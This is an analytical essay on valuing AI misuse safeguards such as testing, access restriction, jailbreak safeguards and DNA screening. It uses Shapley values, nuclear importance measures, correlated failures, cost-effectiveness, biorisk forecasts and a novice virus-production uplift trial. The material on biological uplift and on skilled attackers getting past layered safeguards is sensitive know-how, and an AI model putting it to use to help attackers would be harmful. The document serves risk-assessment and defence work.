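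$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\,\big]$$

Here *v* is how much a set of measures reduces total loss, and *n* is the number of measures. Two measures can be ordered in only two ways.

Suppose the developer can decline to restrict access when restriction would cost more than it saves, but bears the cost of any test it runs. In the costly case, restriction on its own then contributes zero rather than −10, because the developer declines it.

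| | Restriction, cheap case | Test, cheap case | Restriction, costly case | Test, costly case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction added first | 130 | 2.6 | 0 | 99 |
| Test added first | 137.6 | −5 | 104 | −5 |
| Shapley value | 133.8 | −1.2 | 52 | 47 |

In each case the two scores add up to the total improvement, which is 132.6 in the cheap case and 99 in the costly one. Contributions calculated by removing one measure at a time don't add up this way. In the costly case, removing the restriction loses 104 and removing the test loses 99. If a developer and an outside testing laboratory each claimed what would be lost without them, they would claim 203 in total for an improvement of 99. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers Shapley values to counterfactual impact (what would change if one party did nothing), partly because counterfactual impact leads to problems like this when several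 parties are involved.

The scores depend on the rule that lets the developer decline a restriction, though. If the developer had to impose a restriction even when it wasn't worthwhile, restriction would score 47 in the costly case and testing 52, which reverses their order. The model, the attackers and the test are the same under both rules, so a difference of 5 between two Shapley values can result from the choice of rule alone.

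### What Shapley values cannot decide

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as its "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A developer deciding what to do next already has some safety measures, which it didn't assemble at random.

In the cheap case, the test has a negative score, but a developer that can already restrict access would be wrong to drop it for that reason, because running the test reduces the developer's loss by 2.6. The score is negative only because half of it comes from a situation in which the developer tests a model but can't act on the result.

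The same error can happen in the other direction. In the costly case the test scores 47, but if a government has ordered a restriction that will stay in place whatever the test finds, the test is worth −5. Suppose instead that the developer has already paid for the test but must spend an extra 80 to build a vetting system before it can restrict anything. The system looks too expensive because restriction scores only 52, but the ability to restrict would now reduce the loss by 104, so the developer should build it.

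The relevant number for a decision is a measure's marginal value given what is already in place or certain to happen. Shapley values are more useful for dividing costs or credit. Serrano treats them as a way to determine what each party *should* receive, on the principle that those who contribute more to the groups they join should be paid more. Once a developer and a government laboratory have agreed that testing is worthwhile, they could use Shapley values to negotiate who pays for it.

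### Importance measures from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have a related problem when they decide which of a reactor's thousands of components to improve and which to maintain most carefully. They use importance measures, which compare the current risk with the risk if one component always worked or always failed.

Let *Q* be the current probability of an accident, *Q*(works) the probability if the component never fails, and *Q*(fails) the probability if it has certainly failed. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define three of these measures as follows:

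$$\text{Birnbaum importance} = Q(\text{fails}) - Q(\text{works})$$

$$\text{Risk reduction worth} = \frac{Q}{Q(\text{works})} \qquad \text{Risk achievement worth} = \frac{Q(\text{fails})}{Q}$$

Birnbaum importance, which dates from 1969, is the rate at which the probability of an accident rises as a component becomes less reliable. Haugen and Rausand suggest calculating it from rough estimates, then spending most of the effort on finding good data for the components that score highest. The measure's weakness is that it ignores how likely the component is to fail, so a missed detection scores the same whether a test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models or 2 per cent.

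The two ratios, risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth, depend on the current failure rate. Vesely, Davis and colleagues developed them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983). Engineers use the first to choose what to improve and the second to choose what to maintain.

We can apply both ratios to the triggered restriction if we replace the accident probability with expected harm. The test fails when it misses a dangerous model, and the restriction fails when it prevents none of the harm.

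| Component | Harm now | Harm if it never fails | Harm if it always fails | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 48 | 10 | 200 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Restriction | 48 | 40 | 200 | 1.2 | 4.2 |

The developer depends equally on both components, since harm returns to 200 if either one stops working. But the test has much more room for improvement. Halving its miss rate would reduce expected harm by 19, while halving the restriction's leakage would reduce it by only 4. A team planning to spend its next month on stricter identity checks should probably work on the test instead, unless the identity checks are far easier to improve.

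Neither ratio includes costs. Mancuso, in *Portfolio optimization of risk management actions in safety critical systems*, objects that ranking measures by importance ignores both cost and feasibility. In the example, a test that flagged every model would score as a perfect improvement because it would never miss a dangerous one. But it would be useless, because the developer would restrict every model and still pay 5 for the test. The total loss in the costly case would be 215, compared with 101 for the original test.

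Importance measures can also mislead when components overlap. If two filters block the same requests, losing either one alone adds no risk, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1, the lowest possible. Switching off both because neither seems important would remove all their protection. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warned the US nuclear regulator about this problem and about the arbitrary cutoffs plant operators used to decide which components were important. In some cases, a risk achievement worth above 100 was enough by itself. Other cases used different cutoffs, and nobody knew how these choices related to the actual risk of an accident.

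The committee thought that decisions are best based on the risk itself, and that importance measures are for when a decision's effect on the risk is hard to calculate. That effect is easy to calculate for two safeguards, so the decision here should be based on the table of total losses. A developer with dozens of safeguards and no complete model may have nothing better than importance measures.

### Shared failure

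Expected harm under a triggered restriction is 48, which is 24 times the figure an analyst could get by treating the test and the restriction as layers, each catching some of what the other misses. People often describe safety measures this way. In the example, the test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and the restriction lets through 5 per cent of the harm, so the analyst would calculate that together they let through 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 per cent, leaving expected harm of 2.

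The analyst wrongly treats the two failures as independent. A triggered restriction takes effect only if the test flags the model, so it fails whenever the test misses a dangerous one. A standing restriction applies whatever the test result, so expected harm is 10 however bad the test is.

To get the harm down to 2, the developer would have to use the test for something other than triggering the restriction, such as deciding which models to repair. Suppose it keeps a standing restriction and repairs every model that the test flags, and that each repair removes the danger. Harm then occurs only if the test misses a dangerous model and the restriction leaks, so expected harm is 0.2 × 0.2 × 50 = 2. In the cheap case the total loss is 67, plus the cost of repairing the 24 per cent of models that the test flags. This beats a triggered restriction only if each repair costs less than about 1.7.

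Shared failure matters more as the harm from a dangerous public model rises. If that harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, a triggered restriction would lose 499 in the cheap case, including 400 from missed models, while a standing restriction would lose 160. A standing restriction would be better even in the costly case, losing 300 compared with 533 for a triggered one. It becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds about 3,870 in the costly case, but only about 1,070 in the cheap case. So in the cheap case, a developer that estimates the harm at 1,000 would be wrong to rely on the test if the true harm were more than about 7 per cent higher.

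Failures can also be partly shared. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes. If ten safety techniques each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10 per cent, so nine of the ten add no protection.

For cases in between, take two filters that miss a share *a* and a share *b* of attacks, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses. The share that gets past both is

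$$P = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Suppose each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent, so the second filter stops less than half of what the first one misses. A second filter that missed 30 per cent of attacks independently of the first would be a better addition, because only 3 per cent would get past both. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails for the same reasons.

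Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe, mainly by training or design, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many failure modes. They left out safety evaluations and most controls on how people use a model, but regard such approaches as promising extra layers because they work so differently from the seven. Testing and restriction could still fail together. One failure mode on Dung and Mai's list is that developers are unwilling to make the sacrifices safety requires, and a company in a hurry to launch might both shorten its tests and loosen its vetting.

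Skilled attackers can also cause vetting and the model's safeguards to fail together. Suppose 10 per cent of attackers are skilled and get past each layer 90 per cent of the time, while the rest get past each layer 1 per cent of the time. On average, each layer lets through 9.9 per cent of attackers, and multiplying the averages suggests that about 1 per cent get past both. But 81 per cent of skilled attackers get past both layers, so the true figure is about 8.1 per cent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends making the attacker's skill a separate variable that affects each relevant step. The analyst calculates the result for each level of skill and only then takes the average.

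### Cost per unit of harm averted

Developers and regulators with limited budgets often rank measures by cost-effectiveness, the cost of a measure divided by the harm it averts. A standing restriction averts 190 of harm in the example, and a triggered one averts 152. The table adds a third case in which restricting costs 40.

| Cost of restricting | Cost per unit averted, standing | Cost per unit averted, triggered | Total loss, standing | Total loss, triggered |
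|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 50 | 62.6 |
| 60 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 70 | 67.4 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.35 | 210 | 101 |

The triggered restriction has the better ratio in every row. But if restricting costs 40, it has a higher total loss than the standing restriction because it averts less harm. Since the developer can choose only one of the two, it should compare the extra cost of the standing restriction with the extra harm averted, rather than compare the ratios. Moving from a triggered to a standing restriction averts another 38 of harm. If restricting costs 40, the move costs an extra 25.4, or 0.67 per unit of harm averted, so it is worthwhile. If restricting costs 60, the move costs an extra 40.6, or 1.07 per unit, which is slightly more than the harm it averts.

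The ratio of cost to harm averted also depends on how the analyst classifies losses. Suppose a standing restriction averts 190 in harm, and its losses of 60 consist of 10 for staff and 50 in lost legitimate use. If lost use counts as a cost, the ratio is 60 ÷ 190 = 0.32. If it counts as a harm, the restriction averts only 190 − 50 = 140, and the ratio is 10 ÷ 140 = 0.07. The second method makes the restriction look more than four times as cost-effective, although its net benefit is 130 either way. This particularly affects comparisons between tests and restrictions, because most of the loss from a test is money the developer spends, while most of the loss from a restriction falls on users.

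A 1993 executive order by President Clinton directs US agencies to choose the approach that maximises net benefits, unless a statute requires a different one (quoted in GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). Agencies must also consider not regulating, and take account of costs and benefits that are hard to quantify.

Ranking by ratio works well when the budget is fixed, the measures don't affect one another and the developer can buy any amount of each. It can fail when large measures must be bought whole. Suppose a developer has 60 to spend. A filter costs 20 and averts 60 of harm, and a vetting system costs 60 and averts 150. The filter has the better ratio, so the developer buys it first, can't afford the vetting system with what's left, and averts 60 of harm instead of 150.

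### Choosing combinations

Adding measures one at a time can fail even without a budget limit. In the costly case, a developer with neither measure would raise its total loss by 5 if it added only a test and by 10 if it added only a restriction. It would therefore adopt neither and accept a loss of 200, although adopting both would reduce the loss to 101. The same could happen if a government laboratory were deciding whether to test and a developer were deciding whether to prepare for restricted access, with each waiting for the other to commit.

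In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019) criticise a common procedure in industrial safety for this reason. Managers find the component with the greatest effect on risk, choose a measure to protect it, and repeat until the risk is acceptable or the money runs out. The alternative is to compare whole combinations of measures. In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) tried this on the airlock of a nuclear power plant and found that, at various levels of spending, it left considerably less risk than choosing measures one component at a time.

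To compare combinations, an analyst lists them all and discards any for which another is at least as good on both harm and cost and better on at least one. In the example, this removes the two combinations in which the developer tests but ignores the result. Release, a triggered restriction and a standing restriction remain, and the choice among them depends on how much the developer or regulator will pay to avert harm.

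The number of combinations doubles with each additional measure. The 27 measures in the expert survey by Uuk and colleagues would give 134 million combinations, and the analyst would need to estimate the harm for each. The 2019 paper's algorithm saves some work by skipping groups of combinations that can't meet the budget or other constraints, such as a rule against using two measures together. Analysts can also check how many of the remaining combinations include a particular measure. If all of them do, the developer can adopt that measure before deciding on the rest.

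## What forecasts, trials and past restrictions show about effects

The calculations so far depend on how much a model helps attackers and how much of that help a restriction or safeguard would remove. Both numbers are hard to find. Researchers have tried to estimate them by surveying experts and by having novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Most of this evidence is about biological risk.

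### Forecasts of epidemic risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. Respondents also estimated how that probability would change if AI reached certain capabilities and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

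| Assumption | Median expert forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI controls and DNA screening | 0.4% |

The AI controls combined a requirement that frontier models have closed weights with safeguards against jailbreaks. Under DNA screening, major economies would require makers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

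By these medians, the precautions remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about 89 per cent. For epidemics of at least 100,000 deaths, that would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth about $7 billion at $8 million per death. With Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would prevent about 21,000 deaths a year, worth $170 billion. Subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate, because the median expert may differ from one question to the next. DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI, so part of the reduction may come from the 0.3 per cent baseline.

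The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives only the combined effect of the AI controls and DNA screening, so the effect of adding the AI controls to screening could vary widely. If screening alone would remove 80 per cent of the 0.95-point increase, 0.19 points would remain, and the AI controls would remove another 0.09. If screening alone would remove 20 per cent, 0.76 points would remain, and the AI controls would remove another 0.66. Both cases fit the forecast, but the AI controls remove about seven times as much of the increase in the second.

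Closed weights and jailbreak safeguards are hard to value separately, because each does little without the other. The 0.4 per cent forecast is for a model that has both but that the public can still use. Trusted access would presumably leave less risk.

Most respondents thought that AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute, working with the pandemic prevention non-profit SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so by April 2025. That test determined which forecast applied, although pre-deployment testing wasn't one of the precautions.

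To see what such a result could be worth, suppose that the precautions cost $5 billion a year and remove 89 per cent of any risk AI adds. A government that trusted the respondents' expectations would expect no added risk and would not adopt the precautions. After the test, it would expect AI to add 1.2 percentage points of risk. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the precautions would avert about $8.6 billion of harm a year, a net gain of $3.6 billion a year.

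The median forecast is higher if AI matches virologists on a test than if it enables half of non-experts to make influenza, which is odd because making the virus is much closer to an attack. Perhaps respondents took the test score as a sign that AI would be dangerous in other ways too. The gap may also be noise in a sample of 46.

### What agreement among experts measures

The survey by Uuk and colleagues included testing, staged release and identity checks. For each of four areas of risk, 76 experts rated how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce it, but they did not estimate probabilities. About 40 per cent worked in academia, 40 per cent in non-profits and 8 per cent in industry. At least 91 per cent thought each measure was technically feasible, so feasibility ratings differed little between measures.

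The 62 to 87 per cent support for third-party audits before deployment does not show whether their effect is large or small. Suppose every expert thinks a reporting rule removes 2 per cent of the risk, while 62 per cent think an audit removes half of the risk and the rest think it removes none. More experts agree that the reporting rule works, but their average estimate is that it removes 2 per cent of the risk and the audit removes 31 per cent.

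The experts also assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. A voluntary audit that a developer can ignore, such as the US government's tests of hacking ability, would deserve a lower rating.

Support was lower, at 51 to 78 per cent, for red lines set by an outside party that would halt development or deployment if a model crossed them. This ordering is odd because an audit may change nothing without a rule for acting on its results. Perhaps the experts doubted that anyone could draw the lines well, or assumed that developers would respond to bad audit results anyway. An analyst would need to know the reason before using the audit figure in a calculation.

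### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured the effect of access to AI directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. All participants worked without human help in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

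The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

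Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives each task's success rates in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

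The main result, in the bottom row, is based on five completions in the internet group and four in the AI group. Two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from a completion rate three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and finished cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.69 to 2.35. They added this analysis because the planned one had too few successes to be informative, so it deserves less weight than a planned result.

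AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video may teach sterile technique better than a written explanation.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose a developer initially saw a 20 per cent chance that AI doubled a novice's odds and an 80 per cent chance that it had no effect. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the trial's negative result should lower the probability of a doubling only to about 14 per cent. A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6 per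 cent.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion rates, calculated from the published counts, runs from 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The extra 10 per cent of graduates in Righetti's scenario is outside this range, and influenza is harder to make than the virus in the trial. Mid-2025 models were therefore probably below Righetti's threshold, at least for novices with eight weeks to work.

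### How well forecasters predicted the result

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before seeing the results. The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. The last column gives the rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

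| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. But the harm that a restriction averts depends on how much AI adds to success, and the virologists were closer than the superforecasters on the relative increase. Their medians imply that AI raises success by a third, close to the pooled model's estimated ratio of 1.32, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. In percentage points, the superforecasters were slightly closer, expecting AI to add 8 points while the virologists expected 10. With so few virologists, this comparison doesn't establish whose estimates a risk model should use.

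Experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to match virologists on a test about five years later than it did, while those who forecast the trial greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, a single correction for optimism or pessimism wouldn't fix both. An analyst has to check separately how fast test scores will rise and how much a given score helps an attacker.

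Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The fall in the median was small compared with the original disagreement, in which the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

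Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change the forecast risk of an outbreak. If 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group, the median forecast would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 per cent. A fivefold difference in success rates therefore only about doubles the forecast risk. This agrees with Righetti's finding that better laboratory skills alone add limited harm, because attackers still face other obstacles.

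These answers give a rough value for a perfect restriction. If AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, taking it away would avert 0.4 percentage points of annual risk. For an outbreak with 100,000 deaths, that is 400 expected deaths a year, or about $3 billion. For an outbreak with 2.5 million deaths, it is 10,000 expected deaths a year, or about $80 billion, which is more than the $67.6 billion estimated earlier for restricting a model like Mythos Preview on cyber grounds. Which of the two risks ranks higher therefore depends on the assumed size of the outbreak, which no laboratory trial can test.

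The forecasters' median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 one, so they didn't expect a fivefold effect soon. Linear interpolation between their answers gives an outbreak risk of about 0.42 per cent at an 11 per cent success rate. At that risk, if each outbreak killed 100,000 people, a perfect restriction would avert about 120 expected deaths a year, valued at $1 billion.

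### What a restriction would have averted in the trial

The two groups in the trial resemble two release policies. The AI group had what a public release without safeguards would provide, and the internet group lived under a perfectly enforced ban on every model. If AI multiplies the success rate by *R*, the share of successes that such a ban would prevent is

$$1 - \frac{1}{R}$$

| Estimate for the core tasks | *R* | Share of successes prevented |
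|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.69 | −45% |
| Central estimate | 1.32 | 24% |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.35 | 57% |

The negative figure would mean that the ban made novices more successful, for example because AI had been misleading them. That is possible but unlikely, since the pooled model gives a 78 per cent chance that AI helps.

These figures are too high for a restriction on a single model. Hong and colleagues blocked all the models, whereas people who lost access to only one in 2025 could have switched to another of similar quality.

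In other respects the figures may be too low. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual Use In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. Treated as a ratio of success rates, this implies that a ban would prevent 76 per cent of successes, about three times the laboratory estimate. The laboratory figure is more relevant to an attacker who has to grow a virus, and the computer-based figure to one who only needs a plan or can pay someone else to do the physical work.

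In the computer-based study, the models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't using the models as well as they could have. Participants in the laboratory may also have underused the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But participants who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use wouldn't necessarily have helped. If people learn to use models better, restricting even an old model could become more valuable than the trial suggests.

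In the computer-based study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses despite the models' safeguards. Much of that information also has legitimate uses, and developers may have chosen not to block it. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt low estimates of the capability that ordinary users retain under safeguards.

Skilled attackers are a separate problem. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, argues that help for novices is probably the wrong thing to measure for existential risks. Hong and colleagues note that trained users can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which the novices often couldn't. A biologist might therefore gain much more than a novice from the same model. Vetting would also do less to stop a biologist with a university post, because a trusted-access programme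 for biology would approve that kind of applicant.

The trial was slow as well as small. It ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, so waiting for them would have delayed a release by about six months on top of the eight weeks of laboratory work. Such trials are more useful for checking cheaper tests than for deciding on individual releases. If a model matches expert virologists on a benchmark but raises novices' success by only about a third, evaluators learn that a high score on that benchmark doesn't prove a large increase in risk. They would have to repeat the trial occasionally, because the relationship between benchmark scores and novices' success could change as models and users improve.

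### Measuring a restriction in use

Surveys and trials estimate what a restriction might do. Comparing harm before and after a real restriction would be more direct, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, Anthropic's sudden suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 is weak evidence of what restrictions do, even though it resembled a natural experiment (an event that changes access for reasons unrelated to the harm being studied). The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days, so attackers had hardly started using it and there was little harm for the suspension to reduce.

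Even a longer period of access might not have had a visible effect. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* puts the harm from an API with safety filters at $39.3 billion a year. At that rate, a month's suspension would remove at most about $3.3 billion of harm, or 8 per cent of that month's cybercrime. The change would be too brief to show up in annual totals of victims' complaints, and it would be even smaller if attackers switched to other companies' models.

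A comparison group helps to separate a restriction from everything else that changes at the same time. Suppose that after a restriction, attacks on newly discovered software flaws fall by 20 per cent, while thefts using bought passwords, which the model doesn't help with, fall by 15 per cent. The estimated effect of the restriction is the difference between the two changes:

$$-20\% - (-15\%) = -5\%$$

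An analyst who looked only at the software attacks would estimate an effect four times as large. But the comparison would overstate the restriction's effect if some attackers switched from exploiting software flaws to buying passwords, because thefts with bought passwords would then fall less than they otherwise would have.

Researchers who measure a restriction's effect on only one platform can also miss harm that moves elsewhere. In January 2026 the social network X limited image generation by its chatbot, Grok. A count of the sexual images of real people that users made with Grok could show what happened on X, but it would leave out any images those users then made with open models on their own computers. The harm to the people pictured depends on the total. A drop in victims' complaints across several platforms would be better evidence that the limits reduced harm, unless publicity about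 the limits had also changed how willing people were to complain.

A single comparison can also hide how quickly an effect fades. Suppose a restriction prevents 30 per cent of attacks in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 10 per cent in the third and none after that, because attackers have found substitutes. The average over the year is 5 per cent, so a study that stopped after a month would overstate the first-year effect sixfold. Researchers should therefore report the effect month by month, at least until an equivalent model appears.

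The harm that a restriction does to defenders is easier to measure, because legitimate users will cooperate. A developer with 2,000 approved security teams could admit a random half of them three months before the rest and compare how many serious flaws each half fixes. If the early half fixed 6,000 and the late half 4,000, the delay would have reduced fixes by an average of two per late team. This would underestimate the harm, because the late teams would also benefit from patches that the early ones shared. Even so, the developer could replace part of its guess about the harm to defenders with a measurement. It couldn't run the same experiment on attackers, because they don't apply under their own names.

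## Where the models fail and how to check them

The expected-harm formulas treat attackers' and defenders' behaviour as fixed. In practice, attackers look for another method when a developer blocks one, and victims who lose money spend more on defence. Both responses change how much harm a measure prevents.

### Displacement

Suppose a restriction would avert 90 units of harm if everyone it excluded gave up. If 60 per cent of them move to a substitute that is 70 per cent as good, it averts

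$$90 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.7) = 52.2$$

units. An analyst who ignored displacement would overstate the benefit by 72 per cent.

The formula assumes that the people who move to a substitute are typical of those excluded. More likely, the most determined attackers do the most harm and are the quickest to find a substitute. If the 60 per cent who move would have caused 90 per cent of the harm, the restriction averts only 33.3 units of harm.

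Attackers can also switch methods, and past success rates may be a poor guide to future attacks. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with invented data on two kinds of attack.

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
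| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with B, and A has the higher overall rate only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would therefore strengthen the defences against A rather than B. If everyone who used A switched to B and succeeded at their group's rate for B, those 1,100 attacks would produce about 919 successes instead of 505.

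Analysts of AI misuse could make the same mistake. If skilled hackers mostly use a model to write exploits and amateurs mostly use it for phishing, exploit-writing will succeed more often even if the model doesn't help with it.

### Profits and defences

Attackers also respond to profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the success rate of an attack from 10 to 20 per cent, that the number of attempts rises in proportion to the profit from each one, and that defenders, if they respond, invest until the success rate falls to 12 per cent.

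| Who responds | Success rate | Attempts, compared with no AI | Harm, if harm without AI is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | The same | 200 |
| Attackers | 20% | Twice as many | 400 |
| Attackers and defenders | 12% | 1.2 times as many | 144 |

A perfect ban on the AI would therefore avert 100, 300 or 44 units. The last figure excludes defenders' extra spending, which the ban would also have saved. The published cyber models include no such response, and nobody has measured which row is closest to reality.

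### The case against fixed probabilities

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment. It ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree, a diagram that splits an attack into steps and gives each a probability. Dozens of experts estimated, for example, how likely terrorists were to pick a particular target or pathogen.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised the department's assessment for mathematical mistakes that corrupted its results and for models far more detailed than the data could support. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, who sat on the committee behind that review, also object in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the department treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. Terrorists choose whatever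 best serves their aims given the obstacles they see, so their choices may change when the obstacles do.

Parnell and colleagues add that before September 2001, experts would have given tiny probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes, so the attack would have looked like an insignificant risk. This argument is weaker, because any particular plot is unlikely in advance, and a tree containing thousands of such plots can still give the right total risk. The problem arises when a defender neglects the low-probability plots, because neglect makes them more attractive to attackers.

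Brown and Cox describe an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. He avoids the two that the defender thinks most likely, since the defender may have prepared for them, and the two least likely, since they may not work. He picks the middle one, so publishing the ranking makes it wrong. Another attacker might choose whatever the defender considers most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would predict the attack correctly. A public ranking of which AI models are easiest to jailbreak could have this second effect.

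Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of working and attack B a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths, assuming an attacker who finds that both would work chooses A.

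| What the attacker can find out first | Defend only against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't do research chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. An attacker who can check B in advance uses it if it would work and tries A if it wouldn't. Against this second attacker, defending both saves an expected 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only B. When the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the least bad worst case, which here is to defend both.

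They also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat, because some will learn that neither attack would work and decide not to try. In the example, research on both attacks reduces the chance of an attempt from 100 to 72 per cent. But every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent.

An AI model could do harm by letting attackers rehearse on a copy of a target's software and find out which attack will work. With no defences, expected deaths in the example rise from 600,000 to 720,000, even though neither attack becomes more likely to work. An analyst who asked only how much the model improves each attack would estimate its marginal risk at zero.

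Supporters of the older method reply that intelligence analysts can take terrorists' knowledge into account when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox (2011) answer that this may be worse than useless when attackers know things the analysts don't. That seems too strong as a general objection to probabilities, which are useful here as long as the analyst applies them to what the attacker might know and then works out what the attacker would do. For example, a defender who thought the three rows of the table equally likely would expect 194,000 deaths if they defended only B and 136,000 if they defended both, so they would correctly defend both.

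### Calculating the attacker's choice

Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives that the committee proposed. All three calculate the attacker's best action, so experts don't have to guess how likely each action is.

- A decision model includes the attacker's choices in the tree. The analyst compares what the attacker expects to gain from each option and assumes that he takes the best one.
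- A three-stage model has the defender invest, the attacker see the investments and strike, and the defender respond with the resources those investments provide. The analyst looks for the investments that limit the damage most.
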